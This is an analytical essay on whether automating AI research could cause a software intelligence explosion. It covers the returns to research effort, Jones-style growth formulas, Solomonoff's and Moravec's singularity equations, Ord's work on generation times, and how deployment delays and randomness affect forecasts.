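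In 2023, Davidson at first concentrated on the run-up to full automation, because he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to begin there. By September, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, he was stressing that full automation of AI research might make software progress about ten times faster, unless something such as diminishing returns prevented it. His 2025 work is about an intelligence explosion driven by software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether automating AI research would cause one, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much progress it might compress into a short period.

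### The record to 2026

So far, AI progress looks more like what Hanson and Christiano described than what Yudkowsky described in 2008. Companies have sold useful AI for years, none of it superintelligent, and each generation has been a recognisable improvement on the last. METR's time horizon followed a fairly steady exponential trend between 2019 and 2025. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, partly by adopting each other's methods. Yudkowsky himself has said that modern neural networks became more capable and general, and did so earlier and faster, than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

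Events have supported Hanson less than this suggests. The software copies of human brains that he expected have not appeared, and a few companies with enormous training runs have done much of the frontier work. Christiano was right that weaker systems would be useful first. But world output is still growing at about 3% a year, so neither of the doublings in his test has happened, and he could still be wrong about their order.

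Davidson was right to expect rapid, continuous growth, but his model underestimated the speed. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, another author's revision of the model, reports that effective compute in the largest training runs had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. Without counting any help from AI, a 10,000-fold increase takes about ten years at the original rate and less than four at the revised one. The faster growth, together with a higher estimate of what existing systems could do, moved the model's date for full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. The 10,000-fold figure for the gap is still a guess.

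Yudkowsky's central claim is about a period in which AI does all the work of AI research, and none of this record comes from such a period. Davidson's own arithmetic shows why the change could be abrupt. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half, so research goes at least twice as fast. It may go faster still, because plentiful AI work on some tasks partly makes up for scarce human work on the rest. If a share x of tasks is automated, his formula gives a speed-up of at least 1/(1 − x) and, with his best guess about how well tasks can substitute for one another, at most the cube of that.

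| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum speed-up | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

The larger figures assume an unlimited supply of AI workers and ignore the compute those workers would need for experiments, so they are not forecasts. But they show that when the share of tasks automated rises steadily, most of the increase in research speed can come at the end. Someone who had watched automation climb from 20% to 50% would have seen research become a few times faster at most, and might reasonably, but wrongly, expect further automation to bring similar gains.

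Fermi faced a similar problem in Chicago. As he had the control rod pulled out in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time. Before the last pull, he told his colleagues that this time it would keep climbing. He could not have learned that from the earlier readings alone, but he understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate when k would pass 1. Nobody understands AI research well enough to make a similar calculation, and its equivalent of k could stay below 1 even after AI has taken over the last human task.

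## Would automated research speed up or run into diminishing returns?

The closest equivalent of Fermi's k for AI research is what economists call the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI did all the research, each doubling of efficiency would take less time than the last with r above 1, and more time with r below 1. The comparison with a reactor is loose, because progress with r below 1 would slow down but continue, whereas a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out.

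Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the idea in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with an imaginary group of identical AI researchers that share a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run only one researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in its first two papers halve the compute each researcher needs, so the same chips can then run two. Together they write papers twice as fast, but the easiest discoveries have already been made, so the next doubling takes more than two papers. The table shows what happens if the number of papers needed triples, doubles or rises by half each time.

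| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, 54... | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8... | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16... | 2, 2, 2, 2... | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75... | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8... | 1.71 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. In the top row, the difficulty triples each time the workforce doubles, so progress slows. In the bottom row, the difficulty rises by only half, so progress speeds up, and the times shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds eight months.

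### Deriving the condition

Economists often describe research with a formula that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply a version of it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here, A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and E is research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because they partly duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly progress gets harder as A rises.

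Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

The top of the fraction is the effect of research effort, and the bottom is the difficulty of further progress. Suppose people still do all the research and their number doubles. The top rises by a factor of 2^λ, so efficiency grows faster for a while. But the bottom rises as A grows, and once it has also risen by a factor of 2^λ, growth is back at its old rate. By then, A has doubled λ/β times, and this ratio is r. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, one doubling of the workforce leads to two doublings of efficiency, so r is 2. If β is 2 instead, it leads to half a doubling, so r is 0.5.

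Full automation changes the calculation because A now determines E. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, research labour is proportional to efficiency, so E = kA, where k is a fixed number. Substituting kA for E gives:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises with A and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

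This matches the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' basic model that a 1% rise in efficiency has to increase the flow of new improvements by more than 1%. In Jones's formula, a 1% rise in A changes the flow by (1 − β)% through the effect of past discoveries and adds λ% through the larger workforce. The total is more than 1% when λ is greater than β.

The derivation leaves out compute for experiments and training data. It also assumes the loop takes no time, so every gain in efficiency immediately enlarges the workforce. Finally, it needs E to rise in step with A. This is easy to justify when models need less compute to run, but much harder when they need less compute to train, because more efficient training gives a company better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this improvement is worth a proportional increase in numbers, but admit that the assumption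 is questionable.

### A tenfold pace after 17 months

To see how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Since λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with the recent rate of software progress. They stop at the ninth doubling, and the table extends their calculation well beyond it.

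| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Efficiency afterwards | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.1 | 32 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 27 days | 16.1 | 128 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 16 days | 17.3 | 512 | 11 times |
| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 | 1 million | 220 times |
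| 30th | 78 minutes | 19.0 | 1 billion | 3,300 times |

The pace of progress reaches ten times its starting level after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

The calculation is cautious in assuming that the first doubling takes as long as it does now, with no jump in speed when millions of AI researchers replace a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson guess that such a jump might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and the exponents stayed the same, the further tenfold acceleration would take less than four months.

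### Infinite progress by month 19

Each time in the table is about 76% of the one before, so even infinitely many of them would add up to only 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The formula that gives a tenfold pace in month 17 therefore also gives infinite efficiency less than two months later.

Different numbers would change that date, but whenever λ is larger than β, the formula implies that the pace becomes infinite at some finite date. The pace is inversely proportional to the time remaining. It has doubled when half of the 19 months are left, reached ten times its starting level when a tenth are left, and reached a hundred times that level when a hundredth, or about six days, is left. The tenfold figure therefore comes from the last tenth of a curve that ends at an infinite pace, which is impossible.

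The beginning of the curve may still be right, so it matters when the formula goes beyond the conditions in which people have tested it. Nine doublings amount to a 512-fold gain in efficiency, which is less than the 700-fold gain in training efficiency that better algorithms have already given language models since GPT-2, so the size of the total gain is not the main problem.

The speed of growth is a much bigger problem. Jones designed the formula for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but in the example the research workforce grows 512-fold in under a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that the formula puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With infinitely many researchers, the formula gives infinite progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries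 depend on earlier ones and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative model in which the quality of existing software limits how much adding researchers can speed up progress at any given time. A huge workforce would still help, but only up to a limit that rises as the software improves. Ho and Whitfill think this deals with the problem but makes the model harder to fit to data.

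From the third doubling onwards, each doubling in the example takes less time than a three-month training run. The formula is therefore most believable for the first two or three doublings, by which time the pace has roughly doubled. The pace reaches tenfold by month 17 only if research keeps speeding up while the doubling time falls to about two weeks. The later rows, where doublings take hours or minutes, show only that something must have slowed or stopped the speed-up by then.

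### Evidence from outside AI

The best-known study of diminishing returns in research is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated β at about 3.1, assuming λ was 1, which makes r about 0.32.

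Dividing productivity growth by growth in research effort gives a similar answer. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho note in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that American productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. This gives an r of 0.27.

If AI research had the exponents that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, the loop would slow sharply. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second would take about 19 months and the third nearly seven years.

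This result does not apply directly to AI, because the value of r depends on how progress is measured. If one measure of a technology rises with the square of another, it doubles twice as often and its r is twice as high. The threshold of 1 applies only when doubling A doubles the research workforce, and national productivity has no such connection to the number of researchers. The American figures show that diminishing returns can be severe, but not whether r for AI is above or below 1.

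The other reason is that the estimate itself is uncertain. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as spending on intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the formula to the same data, allowing for random variation, their best estimate of r was about 0.25. But research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that the 67 years of data were only about as informative about the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations would be.

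Erdil and colleagues also repeated their analysis on 100 randomly resampled versions of the data. In six of them, λ was negative, which would mean that hiring more researchers slows progress. They concluded that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all. There may be good reasons to believe that more research brings more progress, but they have to come from other sources.

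Research on computer hardware has had much higher returns. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of total research spending had produced roughly seven doublings in the computing power a dollar could buy. For AI chips between 2006 and 2022, the figure was about five. Eth and Davidson warn that both numbers may be somewhat too high. The spending paid for equipment as well as people, so an estimate for labour alone would be lower.

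### Estimates for software

Software resembles AI research more closely, and some fields, such as chess, have good records of progress. The makers of Stockfish, a free chess program, have measured its improvement for years. Erdil and colleagues converted its Elo gains into efficiency gains by asking how much extra computing speed would have raised its rating by the same amount. On their scale, a gain of about 99 Elo points counts as a doubling of efficiency.

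Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's central estimates of r for five fields.

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by how much training data it needs | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

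They gave most weight to computer vision, where Epoch AI's range was 0.8 to 2.4. They also made a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on a typical algorithm for large problems becoming 28% more efficient each year while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They advised readers to be especially cautious about this estimate, since neither jobs nor degrees measure how many people were improving those algorithms.

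Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates for things the data left out. They thought better post-training and faster running of models might double r, and new abilities might double it again, so they put r at about 1 to 4. But the data came from a period when researchers had more compute every year, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that these adjustments are guesses. The final range runs from half to twice the threshold, so it gives little reason to favour either side. They conclude that a software-driven explosion is at least decently likely if hardware stays fixed, which seems about as strong a conclusion as the evidence permits.

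Progress could be fast at first even if r is below 1. Suppose full automation cuts the first doubling of efficiency to one month but r is only 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in less than a year before the slowdown becomes severe. If r were 3 instead, the next three doublings would take 19, 12 and 8 days.

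### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a public database of academic work. They then compared the growth in papers with earlier estimates of how quickly algorithms in each field had become more efficient.

They had only one average rate of progress for each field and could not fit the formula in the usual way, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. They deliberately chose vague starting assumptions, under which steady exponential growth was the typical outcome.

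Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields ran from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. All three central estimates favour acceleration after full automation, but the last two intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

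The λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 in the 17-month example are averages of these estimates across the three fields. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They hope the ratio of λ to β is reasonably accurate even if neither number is.

The growth rates of research and efficiency give some information about the ratio r. This helps show whether progress would accelerate, but not how fast, because the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. The next table keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months while lowering λ.

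| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

Values for other research are typically lower. Most comparable estimates in a review table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) are between 0.1 and 0.5, though they come mainly from studies of patents and national economies. Erdil and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of many studies that also found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. If AI research is similar, progress could speed up but still take years to become ten times faster.

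### Crediting researchers with the work of chips

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research inputs directly, rather than through papers, using OpenAI's growth after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They estimated that its spending on compute had risen about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models had risen about threefold. They guessed that compute made up about two-thirds of the cost of research and weighted it accordingly.

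Growth rates like these are easier to combine as logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition. The logarithms are 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency. Two-thirds of 1.3 plus one-third of 0.85 is about 1.15, so r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or about 0.96. This is just below the threshold, but a small error in any of the inputs could move it above.

The same figures show how much the answer depends on compute. Ignoring the growth in chips and crediting the staff with all the progress would give 1.1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.3. The paper counts have this weakness, because compute for AI research was growing quickly while the number of papers grew. Some of the progress attributed to extra authors may have come from extra experiments, or from algorithms that work well only at large scale. Either would make the estimate of r too high for a world in which compute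 had stopped growing.

A fixed stock of chips could reduce r much further. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research output and only labour grows, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the effective r falls to a third of its original estimate. The 0.96 from OpenAI's figures becomes 0.32, and the central estimate of 1.9 for language models becomes about 0.63. All the central estimates would then be below 1, so progress would slow down after full automation.

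This calculation assumes that labour can partly replace compute, and equally well however scarce compute becomes. Substitution could be easier or harder than that. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, but two versions of their model gave opposite answers. Until someone settles this, an estimate of r from papers alone can't show that software would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

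### Who counts as an AI researcher

Counting authors can also miss contributions from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers. Much of the inspiration for these came from work on computer vision, so counting only people who publish on language leaves out the people who developed them. Similarly, Bloom and colleagues had to abandon a study of the falling price of light because they could not work out how to count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it.

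Leaving research out of the count could bias r either way, depending on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the counted research. Suppose efficiency doubles every year. If the number of authors also doubles every year, r is 1. If a wider count that includes neighbouring fields doubles only every two years, the same progress gives an r of 2.

Ho and Whitfill suspect that a wider count would raise the estimate based on OpenAI's inputs, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. But they also note that ideas from outside the big companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work in the largest models. If so, leaving out most academic work would be less of a mistake.

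The measures of progress are just as incomplete, because most estimates cover the main training run and leave out improvements in post-training, scaffolds and tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance in a particular area as much as five times the training compute would have. Including these innovations could raise r if they bring continuing gains, but a one-time fivefold improvement in efficiency would have no lasting effect on the growth rate. A full estimate would also have to count the people who work on post-training, which would offset part of the increase.

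Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software improvement, so they also had to assume the rate was constant. They think the evidence for this assumption is weak, and that progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Better researchers or more of them

All these estimates measure how much compute it takes to train a model, but the acceleration condition depends on how much research the resulting models can do. Ho and Whitfill express the connection more generally, with research effort proportional to A^c, where c is a constant. If doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, c is 1, and if it is worth only 1.4 times as many researchers, c is about 0.5.

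Substituting A^c for E in Jones's formula changes the exponent from λ − β to cλ − β, so progress accelerates only if c times r is above 1. If r is 1.39, c has to be above about 0.72. A c of 0.5 would turn the 17-month acceleration into a slowdown, even if the estimate of r were exactly right.

There are good arguments for both high and low values of c. Chan and colleagues point out that a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case better models would help far more than extra copies. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have had little effect on the world. But they also think it plausible that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the effective compute behind it, which would be evidence in the other direction. They found very little data on whether doubling a model's intelligence helps research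 as much as doubling the number of models.

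## What changes when each AI generation takes less time than the last?

Jones's formula also leaves out the generation time, the length of one round of improvement. If better models make each round shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds might fit into a finite period.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early mathematical version of this idea. The price of computing was then halving about every four years, and he assumed that the speed of this progress depended on how many computer scientists were working on it. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve in two years instead of four. Cheaper computing would then pay for still more artificial scientists. His model has two equations:

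dc/dt = R × x

(1/x) × dx/dt = 0.173 × c

The size of the research community, counting people and machines, is c. The computing power a dollar buys is x. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial scientists, and an R of 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices. The figure 0.173 makes x double every four years if the community stays the same size.

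Solomonoff thought an R of 0.1 was realistic, and at that rate c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Growth is slow for most of that time. The community takes more than five years to double, and it reaches ten times its original size only about 14 months before c becomes infinite and a hundred times about six weeks before. Any spending above zero eventually makes c infinite, but the amount changes when this happens. Spending ten times as much shortens the wait to a little over four and a half years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to between 21 and 22 years.

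He did not take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had already required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. But he considered a hundredfold increase very likely within the 11 years, and compared its effect to relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in a single year.

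The model's main weakness is the assumption that each halving of the price takes the same amount of work, so research never gets harder. Ord points out that chipmakers have needed more and more labour and money to keep up their rate of progress.

### Moravec's equations

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that machines more intelligent than people might create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to work out when this would lead to infinite growth.

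Moravec assumed that each equal addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of its computers by the same factor. If people do all the research at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers do all of it, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, and that speed becomes infinite in a finite time, doubling whenever the time left halves. With 16 years left, it would double after eight years, again after four more, then after another two, and then after one.

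He thought his assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. But he was surprised by how much he had to weaken the assumption to get rid of the infinity, which remained even when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a rule that is only slightly weaker and has no infinity:

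dx/dt = x × (1 + log x)

If x starts at 1, it reaches about 5.6 after one unit of time, 595 after two and 190 million after three. Ordinary exponential growth at the same initial rate would reach only about 20 after three units. The growth of x is called double exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially. Even so, x is finite at every date.

### Generations of 90, 45 and 22.5 days

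Suppose an AI system's ability doubles with every generation. The first generation takes 90 days, about as long as a large training run, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The second ends on day 135, the third on day 157.5 and the fourth just before day 169. Any number of generations can fit within 180 days, so ability grows without limit as day 180 approaches.

Now suppose no generation can take less than 3 days. The first five generations take as long as before and end on day 174, when ability is 32 times its starting level. The sixth would have taken 2.8 days, so it and every later generation take 3 days instead. Ability no longer becomes infinite, but it now doubles every 3 days, which allows 63 more doublings by the end of the year. The table shows the result for other minimum lengths.

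| Shortest possible generation | Doublings in the first year | Ability after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (generations never get shorter) | 4 | 16 |
| 30 days | 9 | 512 |
| 10 days | 23 | 8.4 million |
| 3 days | 68 | About 300 billion billion |
| No minimum | Infinitely many by day 180 | Infinite |

The larger figures are far beyond anything software is likely to achieve, so some other limit would end the process first. But even if no generation could take less than 30 days, which rules out anything close to infinite speed, the year would bring 32 times as much progress as it would if every generation took 90 days. Showing that generation time can't approach zero therefore rules out singular growth, but not an intelligence explosion.

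Ord thinks generation times very probably have a minimum, and he describes a path that could result. At first, AI progress is exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher speed, until ability approaches some ceiling. This assumes that each generation improves ability by a constant percentage. If each generation added a constant amount instead, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear.

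### The gain from each round

The example assumes that a 3-day generation improves ability as much as a 90-day one. That is very generous, because a 3-day training run uses only a thirtieth of the compute of a 90-day run on the same chips. Shorter generations speed up progress only if the gain per generation shrinks by a smaller proportion than the time per generation.

Thirty 3-day rounds fit into 90 days. If each improves ability by about 2.3%, together they double it, as one 90-day round did. If each improves it by 10%, ability doubles every 22 days. If each improves it by only 1%, doubling takes 209 days, and the company would have done better to stick with 90-day rounds.

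Counting gains in doublings makes it easier to compare rounds of different lengths. A fourfold improvement is two doublings, and a 41% improvement is half of one. The average doubling time during a round is its length divided by the number of doublings it brings. Suppose the rounds take 90, 45, 22.5 days and so on, and the gains also halve, from one doubling to a half to a quarter. After 180 days, ability has doubled twice, the same as after two 90-day rounds that each bring one doubling.

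Progress can keep speeding up without getting very far. Suppose the first round doubles ability, and each later round takes half as long as the one before but brings 70% as many doublings. The time per doubling keeps falling towards zero, but even infinitely many rounds would add up to only about 3.3 doublings, so ability levels off at roughly ten times its starting level.

### Why equations reach infinity more easily than machines

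Ord's main mathematical result separates these two requirements. In his model, improvement comes in steps of varying length, and ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if both of the following are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- Ability would eventually pass every finite level if the rounds went on for ever. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

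Ability passes every finite level before a given date if infinitely many rounds fit in before then and their gains add up without limit. Both conditions are necessary. If only finitely many rounds fit in, each adding a finite amount, ability on that date is finite, however large the gains are. Ability also stays finite if the gains add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.

Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times fall towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes 90 days, the second half as long, the third a third as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit. About 31 generations fit into the first year and nearly 1,900 into the first two, but the number completed by any date is finite. If the times instead fall with the square of the generation number, to 90, 22.5, 10 and 5.6 days and so on, all the generations together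 take only about 148 days, and infinite growth within that time becomes possible.

The usual economic models can't show any of this because they use differential equations, in which the rate of progress updates continuously. Each gain immediately speeds up the next, as if the generation time were already zero. One version of Bostrom's equation, dI/dt = I², gives infinite intelligence after exactly one year. The table compares it with the same rule applied in steps, where the system works at a fixed rate for a month or a quarter before it benefits from its own improvements.

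| Time | Continuous improvement | Monthly steps | Quarterly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 9 months | 4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 12 months | Infinite | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 15 months | None | 55 | 7.0 |
| 18 months | None | 5.9 million | 19 |

The three columns are close for the first six months. By the end of the year, the continuous version has become infinite, while the quarterly version has not yet quadrupled. The monthly version never becomes infinite, but it goes from 55 to 5.9 million between months 15 and 18, so the sudden rise still happens, only later.

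### Faster than exponential but never infinite

The stepped columns belong to a class of growth that Ord thinks the field has neglected. A simple example is a quantity that squares at fixed intervals, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Its percentage growth rises at each step, so it grows faster than exponentially, but it can never become infinite because the intervals don't shrink.

In continuous models, this kind of growth occurs only under special rules, such as Moravec's equation of 2003. Ord suggests that such a rule could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of other researchers grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. He admits that this possibility is narrow and that diminishing returns could easily prevent it. In a model with steps, though, this growth is the normal result whenever the gains accelerate and generation times have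 a minimum.

Doubling times alone aren't enough to distinguish repeated squaring at fixed intervals from singular growth. The table compares a system that squares its ability every 90 days with one that doubles its ability in each generation, with generations lasting 90, 45, 22.5 and 11.25 days. Both systems start with an ability of 2.

| Round | Average doubling time in both cases | Squaring every 90 days | Doubling in ever shorter generations |
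|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 4 on day 90 | 4 on day 90 |
| 2 | 45 days | 16 on day 180 | 8 on day 135 |
| 3 | 22.5 days | 256 on day 270 | 16 on day 158 |
| 4 | 11.25 days | 65,536 on day 360 | 32 on day 169 |

The two systems' doubling times match in every round, but one system becomes infinite on day 180 and the other never does. Ord therefore argues that we have to measure generation time separately.

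Singular growth is also not always faster. In one of Ord's examples, ability A is multiplied by 2^A in each round, while the generation times fall too slowly to meet the Zeno condition. If the first generation takes 90 days and ability starts at 1, ability reaches a number with 620 digits in just over six months, but it never becomes infinite. In the other example, generation times fall very slightly faster, but ability rises by only 1, then by a half, then by a third. It is only about 53 after ten years, yet it becomes infinite after about 25 years. Over the next few years, the first kind of growth would be much more worrying.

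A measure can also reach infinity simply because of how it is defined. Suppose an AI system's failure rate on a set of tasks falls from 4% to 3%, 2%, 1% and then zero. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to about 33, 50, 100 and then infinity, but the system has only become fully reliable at those tasks. Ord gives METR's time horizon as a similar measure, because a model could in principle have an infinite time horizon on one kind of work and still lack other important abilities.

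### The effect of a three-month delay

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a fixed delay to the formula that Chan and colleagues used. In their version, the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficient algorithms were some months earlier, because a discovery doesn't help with research until the company has deployed it. The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on current efficiency. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents efficiency from becoming infinite, whatever the value of r.

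If r is above 1, growth is still double exponential in the long run. With r at about 1.39 and a three-month delay, efficiency eventually squares about every 6.4 months. The squaring time is proportional to the delay, so a one-month delay would reduce it to about two months and a three-day delay to less than a week.

The delay also has a large effect well before the original formula becomes infinite. Li and colleagues start with efficiency growing at a rate that, if constant, would double it in 4.5 months. Without a delay, their equation gives a 512-fold gain and a tenfold pace of progress after about 15 months, and infinite efficiency less than two months later. With a three-month delay, it takes about 31 months to reach a 512-fold gain and roughly four years to reach a tenfold pace. The delay adds far more than three months because it applies to every later gain as well.

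This makes the 17-month acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example look much too fast, unless AI can shorten the delay. The minimum generation time also matters a lot. With the same returns to research, a process that gets down to 3-day generations can still be explosive, while one that stays at three months may take years to speed up tenfold.

However, assuming a single fixed delay is probably too pessimistic. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover systems with an additional feedback channel that works instantly, and AI development has some channels that come close. For example, if an AI system finds a way to run an existing model more cheaply, the company may be able to use more copies within days, without training anything new. The average delay would then depend on how much of the progress came from such quick improvements and how much had to wait for new models.

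### How much warning there would be

Li and colleagues also study a version of the model with no deployment delay, in which improvements arrive at random times. The waits between improvements get shorter on average, but any particular wait may be long or short. If each improvement raises efficiency by only 1%, the randomness mostly averages out, and the infinite date has a 90% chance of falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles efficiency, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. They stress that these figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

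The forecast stays just as uncertain, in relative terms, as the date approaches. When improvements are coming ten times as fast, the time remaining is about a tenth as long, but the best and worst cases differ by the same ratio as at the start. A plan to act a fixed number of months before the end would therefore be unreliable even for someone who knew every parameter.

An observer might also take a long time to recognise the acceleration. Li and colleagues consider someone who sees every improvement as it happens and wants to know whether the waits between them are getting shorter or only varying by chance. If each improvement doubles efficiency, their approximate formula implies that this person must see about eight to keep the risk of error at 5%. By then, only about 12% of the expected time is left, or a little over two months out of 19. This person also knows the initial rate and exactly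 how fast it would rise, which nobody watching a real AI company does. If the improvements were small and numerous, the acceleration would become apparent with a much larger share of the time left.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion without randomness. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would see this as a sign of singular growth. The pattern would multiply ability by about 310 in a year, but ability would never become infinite. Whether growth is singular depends on how returns and generation times behave at all higher levels of ability, so measurements over a limited period can provide only weak evidence. He suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

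## Could a generation shrink from months to days in practice?

Until companies report their generation times, outsiders have to estimate them from the steps in each generation: experiments, the main training run, post-training, safety testing and internal deployment. The main training run is probably the hardest step to shorten, so it mostly determines whether the minimum generation time that Ord expects is days or months.

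### Experiments, testing and deployment

A test on a small model can finish within hours, but a promising idea then has to pass a series of larger tests, each of which can start only after the previous one ends. If three such tests take one, four and ten days, they take 15 days in total, however many other ideas the company is testing at the same time. Better algorithms would shorten these tests, and better predictions of their results could make some of them unnecessary. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, though small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale.

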